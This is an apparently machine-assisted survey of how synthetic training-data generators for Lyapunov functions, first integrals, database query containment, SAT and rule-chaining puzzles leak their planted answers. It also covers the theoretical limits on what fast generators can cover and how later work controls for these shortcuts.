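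The easiest choice is f = −∇V, which moves the state straight downhill. For V = x² + 2y², the gradient is (2x, 4y), and the system is

ẋ = −2x, ẏ = −4y.

Reversing the signs and integrating gives back x² and 2y². The same works for any system of this kind, because

V(x) = −∫₀¹ f(sx) · x ds.

A model trained on these systems would only learn to integrate. Alfarano and colleagues give this as an example of the easier sub-problems that Yehuda and colleagues warned about.

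### A denominator that gives V away

Most stable systems also move along the curves on which V stays constant. In the example, the vector (−4y, 2x) points along these curves, because its dot product with the gradient is 2x · (−4y) + 4y · 2x = 0. A generator can add any multiple of this vector to f without making V increase.

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the textbook way to construct such vectors, also scales them to length one. Here this means dividing by the length of the gradient, ‖∇V‖ = √(4x² + 16y²). Multiplying the scaled vector by x² and adding it to −∇V gives

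ẋ = −2x − 2x²y / √(x² + 4y²)

ẏ = −4y + x³ / √(x² + 4y²).

The square root reveals the answer, because the expression under it is a quarter of ‖∇V‖². If a solver guesses that V has the form ax² + by², then ‖∇V‖² is 4a²x² + 4b²y², which must be proportional to x² + 4y². So b = 2a, and V is x² + 2y² up to a constant factor. The factor doesn't matter, since any positive multiple of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function.

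Alfarano and colleagues note that recovering V from ‖∇V‖ is not trivial in general, but is easier than finding a Lyapunov function. Simplifying the equations is unlikely to remove the denominator, so a model could learn to detect it.

### Removing the leaks

The repair is to leave out the scaling. The generator picks two components of the gradient, swaps them, changes the sign of one and sets the rest of the vector to zero. In two dimensions, this gives (−4y, 2x) directly. With the same factor x², the system becomes

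ẋ = −2x − 4x²y, ẏ = −4y + 2x³.

The denominator has disappeared, but the linear terms are still −∇V. To hide them, the generator multiplies each component of −∇V by the square of a random function. If the squares are 9 and 1, the system is

ẋ = −18x − 4x²y, ẏ = −4y + 2x³.

Integrating the linear terms now gives 9x² + 2y², which is not a Lyapunov function. It increases at the point (3, −3), for example. A solver can still try V = ax² + by² and calculate how fast it changes:

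−36ax² − 8by² + (4b − 8a)x³y.

The last term can take either sign and outgrows the others far from the origin, so it has to vanish, which again gives b = 2a. But the method now actually solves the problem, and it works on a system of this form regardless of how it was generated.

The terms of highest degree could also leak the answer, because squaring a random function doubles its degree. If the functions had degree 2 before squaring, like the factors of the sideways vectors, the downhill part in this example would have degree 5 and the sideways part degree 3, so the highest-degree terms would come only from the gradient. The generator therefore limits the functions it squares to half the degree of the other factors, and their coefficients to roughly the square root of the size of the others' coefficients. Finally, it expands and simplifies all the equations.

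*Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025) uses a similar precaution when planting polynomials inside other polynomials. Its generator expands the result and collects the terms before passing it to the model.

### Results on systems from a solver

Alfarano and colleagues trained their main model on a million backward-generated polynomial systems. It found a Lyapunov function for nearly all held-out systems from the same generator.

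An outside test used only those random polynomial systems for which a sum-of-squares solver could find a Lyapunov function. The model solved 73% of these. Generating each one took nearly three minutes of processor time on average, compared with less than a second for a system built backwards from its solution.

Alfarano and colleagues conclude that the model did not learn to invert the generator, because it would otherwise have scored close to zero on forward systems. This is a good argument against shortcuts based on telltale denominators or similar traces, which random systems don't contain. But it doesn't rule out a broader kind of inversion. Any system with a Lyapunov function can be split into a downhill part and a sideways part, and a model that learned to find this split would have both inverted the generator and learned to solve the problem.

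The generator built up to five systems around each V. If some were in the training data and others in the test data, the model could have seen the planted answer before. Such overlaps might partly explain why accuracy on held-out backward systems was 95% with one system per V and 100% with up to five. They can't explain why accuracy on the solver's systems also rose, from 58% to 73%. Seeing several systems with the same V probably helped the model recognise which parts of a system matter. With up to 100 systems per V, accuracy on the solver's systems fell to 68%, perhaps because the data then contained too few different answers.

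### Adding 300 forward examples to a million

The backward-trained model did much worse on a related task, scoring 35% on systems for which a solver had found a barrier function. A barrier function satisfies a weaker condition than a Lyapunov function, because it may also be zero away from the origin.

Adding a few of these systems to the million training examples had a large effect:

| Barrier examples added | Accuracy on barrier systems (%) | Accuracy on forward Lyapunov systems (%) |
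|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 73 |
| 30 | 61 | 75 |
| 300 | 89 | 83 |
| 3,000 | 93 | 85 |
| 30,000 | 95 | 89 |

The model probably already had most of the skill needed to analyse such systems and learned from the 300 examples what kind of answer to give. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it the skill from scratch. Forward Lyapunov examples helped much less with barrier functions, where even 10,000 of them raised accuracy only to 38%.

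Another possible explanation is that the solver's barrier functions follow a simple pattern that the model could learn from a few hundred examples, which would be a leak in the forward data. Alfarano and colleagues also tested their models on random systems that no solver had selected, which helps to separate the two explanations. A smaller version of the model found Lyapunov functions for 2.3% of random polynomial systems with two or three equations. This rose to 9.2% when barrier examples made up 0.1% of its training data, so the examples taught it something useful beyond the solver's own problems.

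These random systems also give a fairer comparison with existing software. On backward-generated systems, the model with 300 barrier examples scored 99% and a standard sum-of-squares solver scored 15%. This test favours the model, as the comparison with Mathematica did. On random systems with two or three equations, the model found Lyapunov functions for 11.8% and the solver for 1.1%. Many of the remaining systems are probably unstable and have no Lyapunov function.

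The backward data contributed little to this result. A model trained only on forward barrier examples reached 11.7% on the same systems. Backward data helped more on random systems with up to five equations, where the mixed model found functions for 10.1% and the forward-only model for 8.0%. The forward data contained no systems with more than three equations, because the solver becomes too slow for larger ones.

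### Later work

Some newer methods avoid training a model to write V in one go. *SLyM* (2026) has a large language model propose the terms of V, then finds their coefficients by numerical optimisation. In the example above, the language model would propose x² and y², and the optimiser would find that b = 2a. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) searches for a formula that fits the given system's trajectories. A method that solves each system separately has no planted training answers to leak.

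Backward generation has also spread to related problems. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FISolver*, trained a language model to find first integrals, which are quantities that stay constant as a system moves. The energy of a frictionless pendulum is an example. Their generator chooses the conserved quantity V and the equation for ẋ, and then solves for ẏ. If V does not depend on time, this gives

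ẏ = −(∂V/∂x) ẋ / (∂V/∂y).

The planted answer can again show up in a denominator. Take V = x²y + y³ and ẋ = y. The second equation is then

ẏ = −2xy² / (x² + 3y²).

The denominator is the derivative of V with respect to y, and integrating it gives x²y + y³, the whole planted answer. Normally, a solver would have to find a suitable factor to multiply the equations by before it could integrate them, but here the generator has left that factor in place. Swapping the gradient components, as the Lyapunov generator does, would avoid the fraction.

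The comparison with Mathematica has the same limitation as Lample and Charton's. On backward-generated problems, FISolver solved 74.7% of a normal test set and 63.7% of a hard one, while Mathematica solved 74.0% and 23.3%. We can't tell from these scores alone whether FISolver used the denominators.

Zhong and colleagues also tested FISolver on forward problems that a specialised solver had labelled. The answers to these problems often had dozens of operations, while those in the basic backward dataset had at most six. To make backward problems that resembled this family, Zhong and colleagues trained their generator on about 2,000 of the solver's answers. After training on these backward problems, FISolver solved 28.4% of the forward problems. Adding 7,000 forward examples, about 2% of the training data, raised this to 35.4%. The gain is much smaller than for barrier functions, perhaps because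 the model had already benefited from forward data indirectly, through the generator.

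## Database query containment: a model that learned the rewriting rules

A generator can leak answers even when a solver supplied the original labels. Because solvers are slow, a generator may start with a few labeled problems and rewrite each one into many more without changing its answer. Yehuda and colleagues tried this on query containment, a problem from database theory, and used the result to illustrate their theorem about what fast generators cannot produce.

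### What containment means

A database query asks for everything that meets a list of conditions. Suppose a table F lists direct flights, so that F(x, y) means there is a flight from x to y, and consider two queries:

p(x) = F(x, y) ∧ F(y, x)

q(x) = F(x, u) ∧ F(u, v)

Query p asks for cities x from which one can fly to some city y and straight back. Query q asks for cities from which one can take two flights in a row. A return trip is two flights in a row, so every answer to p is also an answer to q, whatever flights the table contains. Query p is therefore contained in q, but q is not contained in p. If the only flights go from Athens to Bern and from Bern to Cairo, Athens is an answer to q but not to p.

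Queries that join conditions only with "and" are called conjunctive queries. In 1977, Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin found a way to decide containment for them without considering every possible table. Suciu (2026), in *CSE599d*, a database course, says that p is contained in q exactly if one can replace the variables of q with variables of p so that every condition of q becomes a condition of p. The variable x, which stands for the answer, has to stay x. In the example, u becomes y and v becomes x. Equivalently, one can treat p as a small table with the rows (x, y) and (y, x) and run q on it. If x is among the answers, p is contained in q; otherwise, the table is a counterexample.

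A replacement is easy to check but can be hard to find. Given any graph, let q contain the conditions F(u, v) and F(v, u) for each edge between u and v, and let p describe three cities with flights in both directions between every two. Replacing the variables of q with the three cities then means colouring the graph with three colours so that neighbours differ, which is an NP-complete problem. Containment is therefore at least as hard. It is also in NP, according to a lecture from Northeastern Datalab, because a valid replacement is a short proof of "yes". For "no" there is a small counterexample table, but confirming that q fails on it requires ruling out every possible replacement.

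### A hundred pairs from each seed

The experiment began with seed pairs of queries that a solver had labelled, about half of them "yes" and half "no". To get this balance, Yehuda and colleagues drew the conditions and variables of both queries at random and controlled how constrained each query was, measured as its number of conditions divided by the number of variables available to it. Query p is almost always contained in q when q is much less constrained than p, and almost never when the difference is too small. The two labels are about equally common when q is 2/15 as constrained as p. With ten conditions in p and eight in q, q then has six times as many variables available as p.

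All pairs of a given size then have the same number of conditions and the same ratio, whatever their label. Yehuda and colleagues therefore thought surface features alone were unlikely to help a classifier.

Rewriting each seed produced 99 more pairs with the same label. After training on these pairs, a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, reached 94.2% accuracy on new pairs made the same way.

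Yehuda and colleagues also tested the network on two sets of pairs that did not come from rewriting. The first contained every possible small pair, about 537 million. The answer to more than 90% of these is "no", so always answering "no" would score above 90%. The second contained large pairs from the balanced sampling procedure, with ten conditions in p and eight in q. The network was less accurate outside the rewritten data, and the researchers concluded that the original score had overstated its ability.

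The different mix of labels explains little of such a drop. If the rewritten test pairs were evenly split between the two labels, an overall accuracy of 94.2% means the network was right on at least 88.4% of the pairs with each label, so changing only the mix could not push its accuracy below 88.4%. Input size is a more serious alternative explanation. Long inputs are hard for recurrent networks, so a drop on large pairs alone would not prove that the network had used a shortcut. The small pairs are useful because their length can't explain a drop.

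### Rewrites that point towards the label

The paper infers from the drop in accuracy that the network had exploited the way the data was made, but doesn't identify which feature the network used. The list of rewrites in its supplement suggests a likely one.

| Rewrite | Used on "yes" pairs | Used on "no" pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two variables into one | in p | in q |
| Split one variable into two | in q | in p |
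| Add a condition | to p | to q |
| Delete a condition | from q | not used |
| Shuffle the conditions | in p or q | in p or q |

Adding a condition or merging two variables makes a query stricter, while deleting a condition or splitting a variable makes it looser. If p is contained in q, it stays contained when p becomes stricter or q looser. If p is not contained in q, it stays that way when p becomes looser or q stricter. Every rewrite except shuffling therefore moves "yes" pairs in one direction and "no" pairs in the other.

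The lengths alone could give the label away. In a "yes" pair, p can only gain conditions and q can only lose them. In a "no" pair, q can only gain conditions and the length of p never changes. Suppose that all seeds have the same lengths and that the generator picks each rewrite on the relevant list equally often. A solver can then answer "yes" whenever p has become longer relative to q, and "no" otherwise. It is always right on "no" pairs. It is wrong on a "yes" pair only if none of the rewrites changed a length, which for k rewrites in a row has probability (2/3)ᵏ. The accuracy of this rule is

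1 − (2/3)ᵏ / 2,

or 85% after three rewrites and 93% after five. The rule never looks at which variables the conditions share, although containment depends on exactly that.

The same rewrites also unbalance the seeds, which started at the ratio where both labels are equally likely. Making p stricter or q looser lowers the ratio, and the changes to "no" pairs raise it, so each pair moves towards the region where random pairs nearly always have its label. A network could learn to estimate how constrained the two queries are, which would work well on rewritten pairs but be useless on the large balanced ones, where the ratio is fixed. This would fit the observed drop, but nobody can tell from the accuracy figures whether the network did this, compared lengths or used something else.

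A safer method would rewrite each query without changing its answers at all. Suciu gives the example

E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(x, w),

where the last condition is redundant because w can always take the same value as y. Adding redundant conditions, renaming variables and shuffling all work equally well on "yes" and "no" pairs, so a generator can apply them without looking at the label. The price is variety. Suciu shows that every conjunctive query has a smallest equivalent form, which is unique except for the names of its variables. A hundred pairs made from one seed in this way would all reduce to the same two smallest forms, so the dataset would contain no more problems than the solver had labelled.

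### What a fast generator must leave out

Yehuda and colleagues proved that no fast generator of correctly labelled instances can cover an NP-hard problem unless NP = coNP. Their argument treats the random bits that produce an instance as a short proof of its label. It requires only that these bits exist, so it doesn't matter how long they would take to find.

The argument also shows which instances go missing. If a fast generator could produce every "no" instance of an NP-hard problem, each one would have a short proof that its answer is "no". Every problem in NP translates into that NP-hard problem, so all "no" instances in NP would have short proofs too, and NP would equal coNP. Unless NP equals coNP, then, every fast generator must miss some "no" instances, such as unsatisfiable formulas or, in query containment, pairs where p is not contained in q. A fast generator can still cover all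 the "yes" instances. Naive planting, for example, can produce any satisfiable 3-SAT formula, because each one has a satisfying assignment that the generator might have drawn first.

Patching the generator can't make it complete, because it misses infinitely many instances. If it missed only finitely many, a designer could store them in a table with their labels and get a complete generator, which the theorem rules out. Combining several generators doesn't help either, because together they form one larger generator. Rewriting has the same limit, because the seed and the list of rewrites prove the label of any derived pair once the seeds' labels are known. The theorem doesn't apply to a solver that may run for exponential time, like the one used for NeuroSAT's training pairs, but such a solver can only label instances small enough for it to solve in practice.

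The covered part can be very narrow. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) describes a generator that produces both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas without a solver. For 250 variables, a pair takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 4 seconds with a leading solver. The satisfiable formulas have a planted assignment. Each unsatisfiable formula contains a fixed core. To build it, the generator picks a few variables, usually as many as a typical clause has, and adds a clause for every combination of signs. Three variables give eight clauses, and any assignment violates one of them. The rest of the formula is filler that imitates the clause lengths and variable frequencies of a target benchmark.

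A program could label all the synthetic formulas correctly by grouping clauses by their variables and looking for the core, a complete set of eight, since no satisfiable formula can contain one. The same program would find almost nothing in ordinary random formulas. A random formula with 100 variables and 426 clauses has on average only 0.56 pairs of clauses that share the same three variables, and the core requires eight such clauses. In Selsam and colleagues' experiment with planted contradictions, a network reached 100% accuracy on formulas with a similar giveaway.

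Gal and colleagues acknowledge the risk of distributional bias. They use their synthetic formulas to supplement solver-labelled data, and report that this improves predictions. Combining the two also limits the harm from any bias, because a network that only detected the core would fail on the solver-labelled unsatisfiable formulas. Accuracy measured on the synthetic formulas alone would mean very little.

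### A problem whose labels can be read off the surface

Yehuda and colleagues go further and describe an artificial NP-hard problem for which every fast generator gives away the answers. In a simplified version, let L be a set of words that fast generators almost never produce, and let each instance consist of a visible bit b followed by a word w. The answer is "yes" if b = 1 or if w belongs to L. Deciding instances with b = 0 is as hard as recognising members of L, but those members are so rare in generated data that the answer there is almost always b. A model could therefore reach nearly perfect accuracy on that data by reading one bit, without learning to recognise members of L.

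The argument requires a suitable set L, which the supplement by Yehuda and colleagues constructs using a master generator. This generator picks a program at random from a slowly growing list and runs it for slightly more than polynomial time. Every fast generator eventually appears on the list, so the master generator also produces fairly often whatever a fast generator produces often. An earlier result by Itsykson and others supplies a still slower generator whose output, at infinitely many lengths, the master generator almost never matches. L is the set of those outputs.

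This argument shows that fast generators rarely produce members of L, but it doesn't show that L is NP-hard, which the lemma claims. That gap looks difficult to close. If L were NP-hard in the usual sense, a fast program could translate any satisfiable formula into a member of L. Running that program on formulas with planted solutions would then generate members of L quickly, which should not be possible. The lemma could still hold if the translation shrank nearly all such formulas to very short words, but that would come close to solving them. The main theorem doesn't depend on this construction.

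Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) treat a related idea more rigorously in *Samplability makes learning easier*. They study "evasive" sets, whose members are easy to recognise but hard to generate. Any efficient generator mostly misses such a set, apart from a limited number of members stored in its code. Suppose the labels look random inside an evasive set and are always 0 outside it. Someone who could draw examples from anywhere in the set could make the labels impossible to learn in polynomial time. If the examples come from an efficient generator, a learner does well by memorising those it has seen and answering 0 to everything else.

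This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that there are large evasive sets with an efficient membership test. Proving the second assumption would also prove that P differs from NP. Blanc and colleagues show without any assumptions that, for a set with no such test, efficient generation can reduce the number of examples a learner needs from exponential to polynomial. Both results concern specially built problems, as does the artificial language, and neither implies that generators for ordinary problems give away planted answers.

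### Incomplete coverage without a leak

Fast generators can produce data with no usable shortcut. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. A generator can draw a key, apply the function to random inputs and use one output bit as the label. No efficient learner can predict these labels much better than by guessing, even after seeing many examples.

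Factoring gives a more concrete yes/no example. A generator multiplies two large odd primes of similar size and keeps only products that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Either both primes also leave a remainder of 1, as in 65 = 5 × 13, or both leave 3, as in 21 = 3 × 7. The question is whether both leave 1. The generator has the answer because it chose the primes, both answers are about equally common, and the two primes are a short proof of either one. Yet nobody has published a fast method of answering without factoring the number.

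The theorem therefore proves that a generator's coverage is incomplete, not that its instances leak their answers. It doesn't establish how many instances a generator misses or whether anyone would come across them in practice. The missing ones could be a tiny share of the instances at each size. The rewritten queries leaked because the rewrites were one-sided, and they would leak just as badly if NP equalled coNP.

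The theorem implies that a test set from a fast generator also has gaps, and that combining that generator with the training generator cannot close them. A high score on such a test therefore can't show that a model also handles the "no" instances that lack short proofs. A slow solver can check some of these instances, but only those small enough for it to solve.

### Can a model outgrow its generator?

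Missing instances would matter less if models learned general methods from incomplete data. Charton, who had seen neural integrators fail on problems from other generators, argued two years after the theorem that they sometimes do. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained transformers to compute the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices and tested them on matrices from seven generators. Some of the results for 5 × 5 matrices, in percent correct, were:

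| Eigenvalues in training | Semicircle test | Uniform test | Laplace test | Positive semicircle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 100 | 34 | 39 | 1 |
| Uniform | 93 | 100 | 70 | 92 |
| Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Positive semicircle | 0 | 5 | 4 | 100 |

The obvious way to generate a random matrix is to draw its entries independently from a normal distribution, which gives eigenvalues that follow the semicircle distribution. This was the worst distribution to train on. The Laplace distribution has more very large and very small eigenvalues, and models trained on it succeeded on all seven kinds of matrix. They even learned semicircle matrices faster than a model trained only on those, reaching 99% after 2.7 million examples instead of 3.6 million.

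Charton planted the answers in the Laplace matrices by taking random matrices, replacing their eigenvalues with newly drawn ones and reassembling them. Choosing the answers first gave better training data here than drawing the problems first, because Charton could control how varied the answers were.

Memorisation can't explain these results. For 8 × 8 matrices, a Laplace-trained model scored 97% or more on every test set, including three in which all eigenvalues were positive, although only 0.4% of its training matrices had that property. The effect was weaker on other tasks. When inverting 5 × 5 symmetric matrices, the Laplace-trained model got 65% right on the semicircle test but only 7% on one of the positive-eigenvalue tests. Charton had suspected that good generators include many extreme cases, but the inversion results didn't support this, so it remains unclear how to choose a generator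 in advance.

In an appendix, Charton suggests that the results "might stand as a counter-example" to the limits described by Yehuda and colleagues. The results don't contradict the theorem, because it is about NP-hard problems and standard software can approximate eigenvalues quickly. The theorem also doesn't cover what a model can learn from the instances it sees. Charton's results do weaken the broader pessimism that Yehuda and colleagues draw from the theorem, since a model can learn to solve kinds of problems that are missing from its training data.

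*Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases* (2023) discusses this difference in difficulty. A Gröbner basis is a standard form for a system of polynomial equations, and computing one can take an enormous amount of computation. The paper argues that earlier models generalised because their problems were moderately difficult and had simple generators. The paper's own transformers failed outside their training distribution. On a well-known family of test systems, their output could not even be read as polynomials.

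More recent evidence of generalisation also comes from an easy problem. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained on chains that took at most four steps to follow also followed chains that took up to eleven. Each step is simple, so the model only had to repeat a procedure it had already learned.

NeuroSAT comes closer to a counterexample, because SAT is NP-hard and the network solved formulas larger than its training formulas and from other families. But its successes on those formulas were satisfying assignments, which anyone can check. On unsatisfiable formulas, it outputs "no" when its search fails, and the instances that every fast generator must miss are unsatisfiable.

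## Rule-chaining puzzles: the number of rules predicts the answer

A fast generator has to miss some instances of an NP-hard problem. If a computer can solve the problem quickly, the generator can cover every instance, because it can draw any instance and then compute the answer. Those instances can still give away their answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied small logic puzzles and two generators, each of which can produce every puzzle of this kind. A neural network trained on either generator's puzzles solved nearly all of them, but did little better than chance on some of the other generator's puzzles.

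### Facts, rules and a query

The puzzles, called SimpleLogic, describe a person named Alice with 5 to 30 adjectives from a fixed list. Each puzzle has some facts (Alice is tender), some if-then rules with one to three conditions (if tender, then homely) and a query (is Alice dull?). The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" if it doesn't. The meanings of the adjectives play no role, so letters can stand for them:

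- Facts: B, C
- Rules: A and B → D; B → E; B and C → F

Forward chaining solves such a puzzle by starting from the facts, applying every rule whose conditions all hold, and repeating until nothing new appears. Here it adds E and F in the first round and then stops, so the queries B, C, E and F are true. D is false because the only rule that concludes D needs A, and nothing establishes A.

The depth of a true query is the number of steps in its shortest proof, so B has depth 0 and E has depth 1. For a false query, depth is how far a solver must search before every possible proof has failed.

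### Two generators for the same puzzles

Drawing uniformly from all possible puzzles would be useless for training, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two generators that first choose each puzzle's size.

The rule-first generator works forward. It draws facts, rules and a query at random and computes the answer by forward chaining.

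The label-first generator plants the answers:

1. Flip a coin for each adjective to make it true or false, and arrange the adjectives in layers.
2. Turn the true adjectives in the first layer into facts.
3. Give each adjective in a later layer a rule whose conditions come from the layer before and have the same label. This provides a proof for the true ones.
4. Add random rules, but discard any rule that has only true conditions and a false conclusion.

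The last step is naive planting, as in 3-SAT, and it leaves a similar bias. If half the adjectives are true, the generator discards about 29% of the random rules with a false conclusion and none of those with a true one. Among the random rules that remain, true adjectives make up about 59% of the conclusions but only 44% of the conditions. By a rough estimate, a solver that only compared how often the query appears as a conclusion and as a condition would be right about two times in three on the largest puzzles. In rule-first puzzles, how often the query appears as a condition is almost unrelated to the answer, so a network that had learned to use this count would make mistakes on them. Nobody seems to have tested whether any network makes these mistakes.

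### Scores that don't carry over

Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 puzzles from each generator, 80,000 for each depth from 0 to 6. They trained BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer, to read a puzzle written in English sentences and answer in a single pass. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent at each depth.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
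| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

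The label-first model did worst on rule-first puzzles of depth 2, although it solved 99% of the depth-6 puzzles from its own generator. Long chains of reasoning therefore can't explain its failure.

Training on both generators seemed to fix the problem, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the label-first generator so that queries had more alternative proofs. This fits Barket and colleagues' worry about neural integrators that a model trained on several generators may learn only each one's patterns.

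The 2023 conference version of *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* reports similar behaviour in T5, another language model, so the failure is not limited to BERT.

### BERT can represent the correct procedure

Zhang and colleagues wrote down weights with which BERT solves the puzzles exactly, so when a trained BERT fails, it is not because the network is too small for the task.

In their construction, the first layer stores each rule with three condition slots and a conclusion, and fills any unused slot with a condition that always holds. Each later layer checks whether a fact or another rule has already established each condition. An established condition scores at least 0.8, and any other scores at most 0.2. The three scores therefore add up to at least 2.4 only if all three conditions hold, in which case the layer marks the conclusion as true.

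One layer thus carries out one round of forward chaining. A BERT with n layers can handle n − 2 steps, so BERT-base can handle ten. The constructed network solved every puzzle up to that depth. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training can find them.

### More rules can only add proofs

Zhang and colleagues begin their explanation of the failure with a basic property of logic, that adding a rule never destroys a proof. In the example above, four of the six possible queries are true. Adding the rule C → A makes A provable, and then D as well, so all six become true. No additional rule could have made E or F false.

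Puzzles with more rules therefore tend to have a larger share of true queries. In rule-first puzzles, 49.9% of queries are true when there are 38 rules, and 92.7% when there are 80. More facts also raise the share, while longer rules lower it, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one.

The number of rules predicts the answer even under uniform sampling, and Zhang and colleagues expect the same of any dataset not deliberately built to prevent it. Clause density similarly predicts whether a random 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. In planted formulas and rewritten database queries, by contrast, a particular step of the generator introduced the bias. The bias in the conditions of label-first puzzles is also specific to their generator.

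This argument does assume something about the distribution, although Zhang and colleagues claim it doesn't. Monotonicity compares a puzzle with the same puzzle plus another rule, but a generator can draw large and small puzzles differently, for example by making rules longer when there are more of them. The label-first algorithm, as published, draws the number of rules separately from the coin flips that set the labels, so the count should not predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues still found a correlation in their label-first data. It may come from selecting queries by depth, which is defined differently for true and false queries.

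### Balancing the rule count

To find out whether BERT used the rule count, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rule-first data in which the count was useless. For every number of rules up to 80, they discarded puzzles until half the queries were true. They also kept the share of puzzles with each number of rules unchanged, since otherwise hardly any large puzzles would have been left. This meant drawing 5.6 million puzzles, ten times as many as they kept, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. The results at depth 6, in percent, were:

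| Training puzzles | Rule-first test | Balanced test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced rule-first | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model lost 7.2 points on the balanced test. Zhang and colleagues say that only its use of the rule count can explain this, but balancing may also have made the test harder, because the model trained on balanced puzzles also lost 2.6 points. Still, that model beat the original by 6.1 points on the balanced test, which is good evidence that the original had relied on the count.

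Balancing also raised accuracy on label-first puzzles, from 57.3% to 68.1%. That closed only about a quarter of the gap to the 99.0% that the label-first model reached on the same puzzles, so the rule count was at most one cause among several.

### Can a generator remove all such features at once?

Zhang and colleagues argue that it can't, at least not at a reasonable cost. Suppose that, among puzzles with certain features, the rarer answer has a share p. To make both answers equally common without losing puzzles of this type, the generator has to draw

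1 / (2p)

times as many. Of the rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have a true query, which gives a factor of about 5.5. If the average length of the facts and rules also lies between 2.65 and 2.75 adjectives, 97.5% are true and the factor is 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, 99.1% are true and the factor is about 56. Each additional feature makes balancing more expensive, and there are countless features to consider.

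A generator can avoid the waste of discarding puzzles by asking two queries about the same facts and rules, one true and one false, such as E and D in the example. A shortcut based only on the shared facts and rules gives both queries the same answer, so it is right for exactly one of them, as with NeuroSAT's paired formulas. This works for any feature of the facts and rules, including the rule count, the number of facts, the average length, any combination of these, and features nobody has thought of.

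The second query takes almost no extra computation, because forward chaining already labels every adjective. The generator only has to drop puzzles in which everything is provable. Matching the two queries for depth would require sampling more puzzles, but far fewer than balancing every feature separately.

This method is older than the argument that joint removal is infeasible. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, asked equal numbers of true and false questions about each set of facts and rules. They also negated half of the questions in such a way that "not" favoured neither answer. Their models reached 99% accuracy, and one trained on proofs of up to three steps scored 97.6% on questions that needed five. Counting rules could not have produced these results, but that doesn't prove that the models learned to chain rules.

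It is less clear what remains after such balancing. In *RobustLR*, Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with equal numbers of true and false statements for each set of facts and rules. They tested it on slightly edited puzzles, for instance with an extra condition in a rule or a negated conclusion. It scored about 15 points lower than on puzzles like those in training.

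Sanyal and colleagues conclude that statistical features can't be the only reason for such failures, because they had balanced their training data to remove such features. But their balancing removes only features of the facts and rules, so a model can still use the number of rules that lead to the query. The drop could come from reliance on such counts or from the unfamiliar edits.

Features of the query also can't all be removed, because some are part of the solution. Checking whether the query is among the facts identifies every true query of depth 0, and checking whether the facts satisfy a rule that concludes the query identifies those of depth 1. A feature that predicted every answer would itself be a solver. A realistic goal is therefore to ensure that no feature that takes much less computation than chaining predicts the answer well.

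Zhang and colleagues also found no evidence that more varied training data would eventually teach a model to reason. Later work on finding paths in graphs, which is equivalent to chaining rules that each have a single condition, is more encouraging. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) compared three generators for such path problems, one of which balanced how many steps ahead the model had to look. A model trained on data from that generator alone was nearly perfect on test problems from all three. Training on a mixture of two SimpleLogic generators had not produced this kind of generalization. When trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead, the model could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

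*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) suggests another remedy, leaving out training graphs with paths too long for the model to follow, because such graphs encourage it to rely on heuristics. This can't fully solve the problem in SimpleLogic, because the deepest queries need only six steps and BERT can represent ten.

### Shortcut controls in a 2026 generator

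Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, use reinforcement learning to train language models on rule-chaining puzzles. Each puzzle normally offers four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows from the facts and rules. The generator, ScaleLogic, builds a proof backwards from each candidate, using new words at every step so that no candidate has a second proof. It leaves one proof intact and breaks each of the others by deleting a fact or rule. In versions with negation, it sometimes reverses the sign of one statement instead. It then merges the facts and rules from all the proofs and adds at most five distracting rules.

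All four candidates share the same facts and rules, so the rule count can't show which one is right. Four further controls close other leaks:

| Control | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| New nonsense words and newly assigned names in every puzzle | Using word meanings or remembering words from training |
| Damaging a fact or rule chosen uniformly at random | Looking for the damage in one fixed place |
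| Negating statements at random | Counting how often "not" appears |
| Shuffling the facts, rules and candidates | Picking the intact proof by its position, since the generator builds it first |

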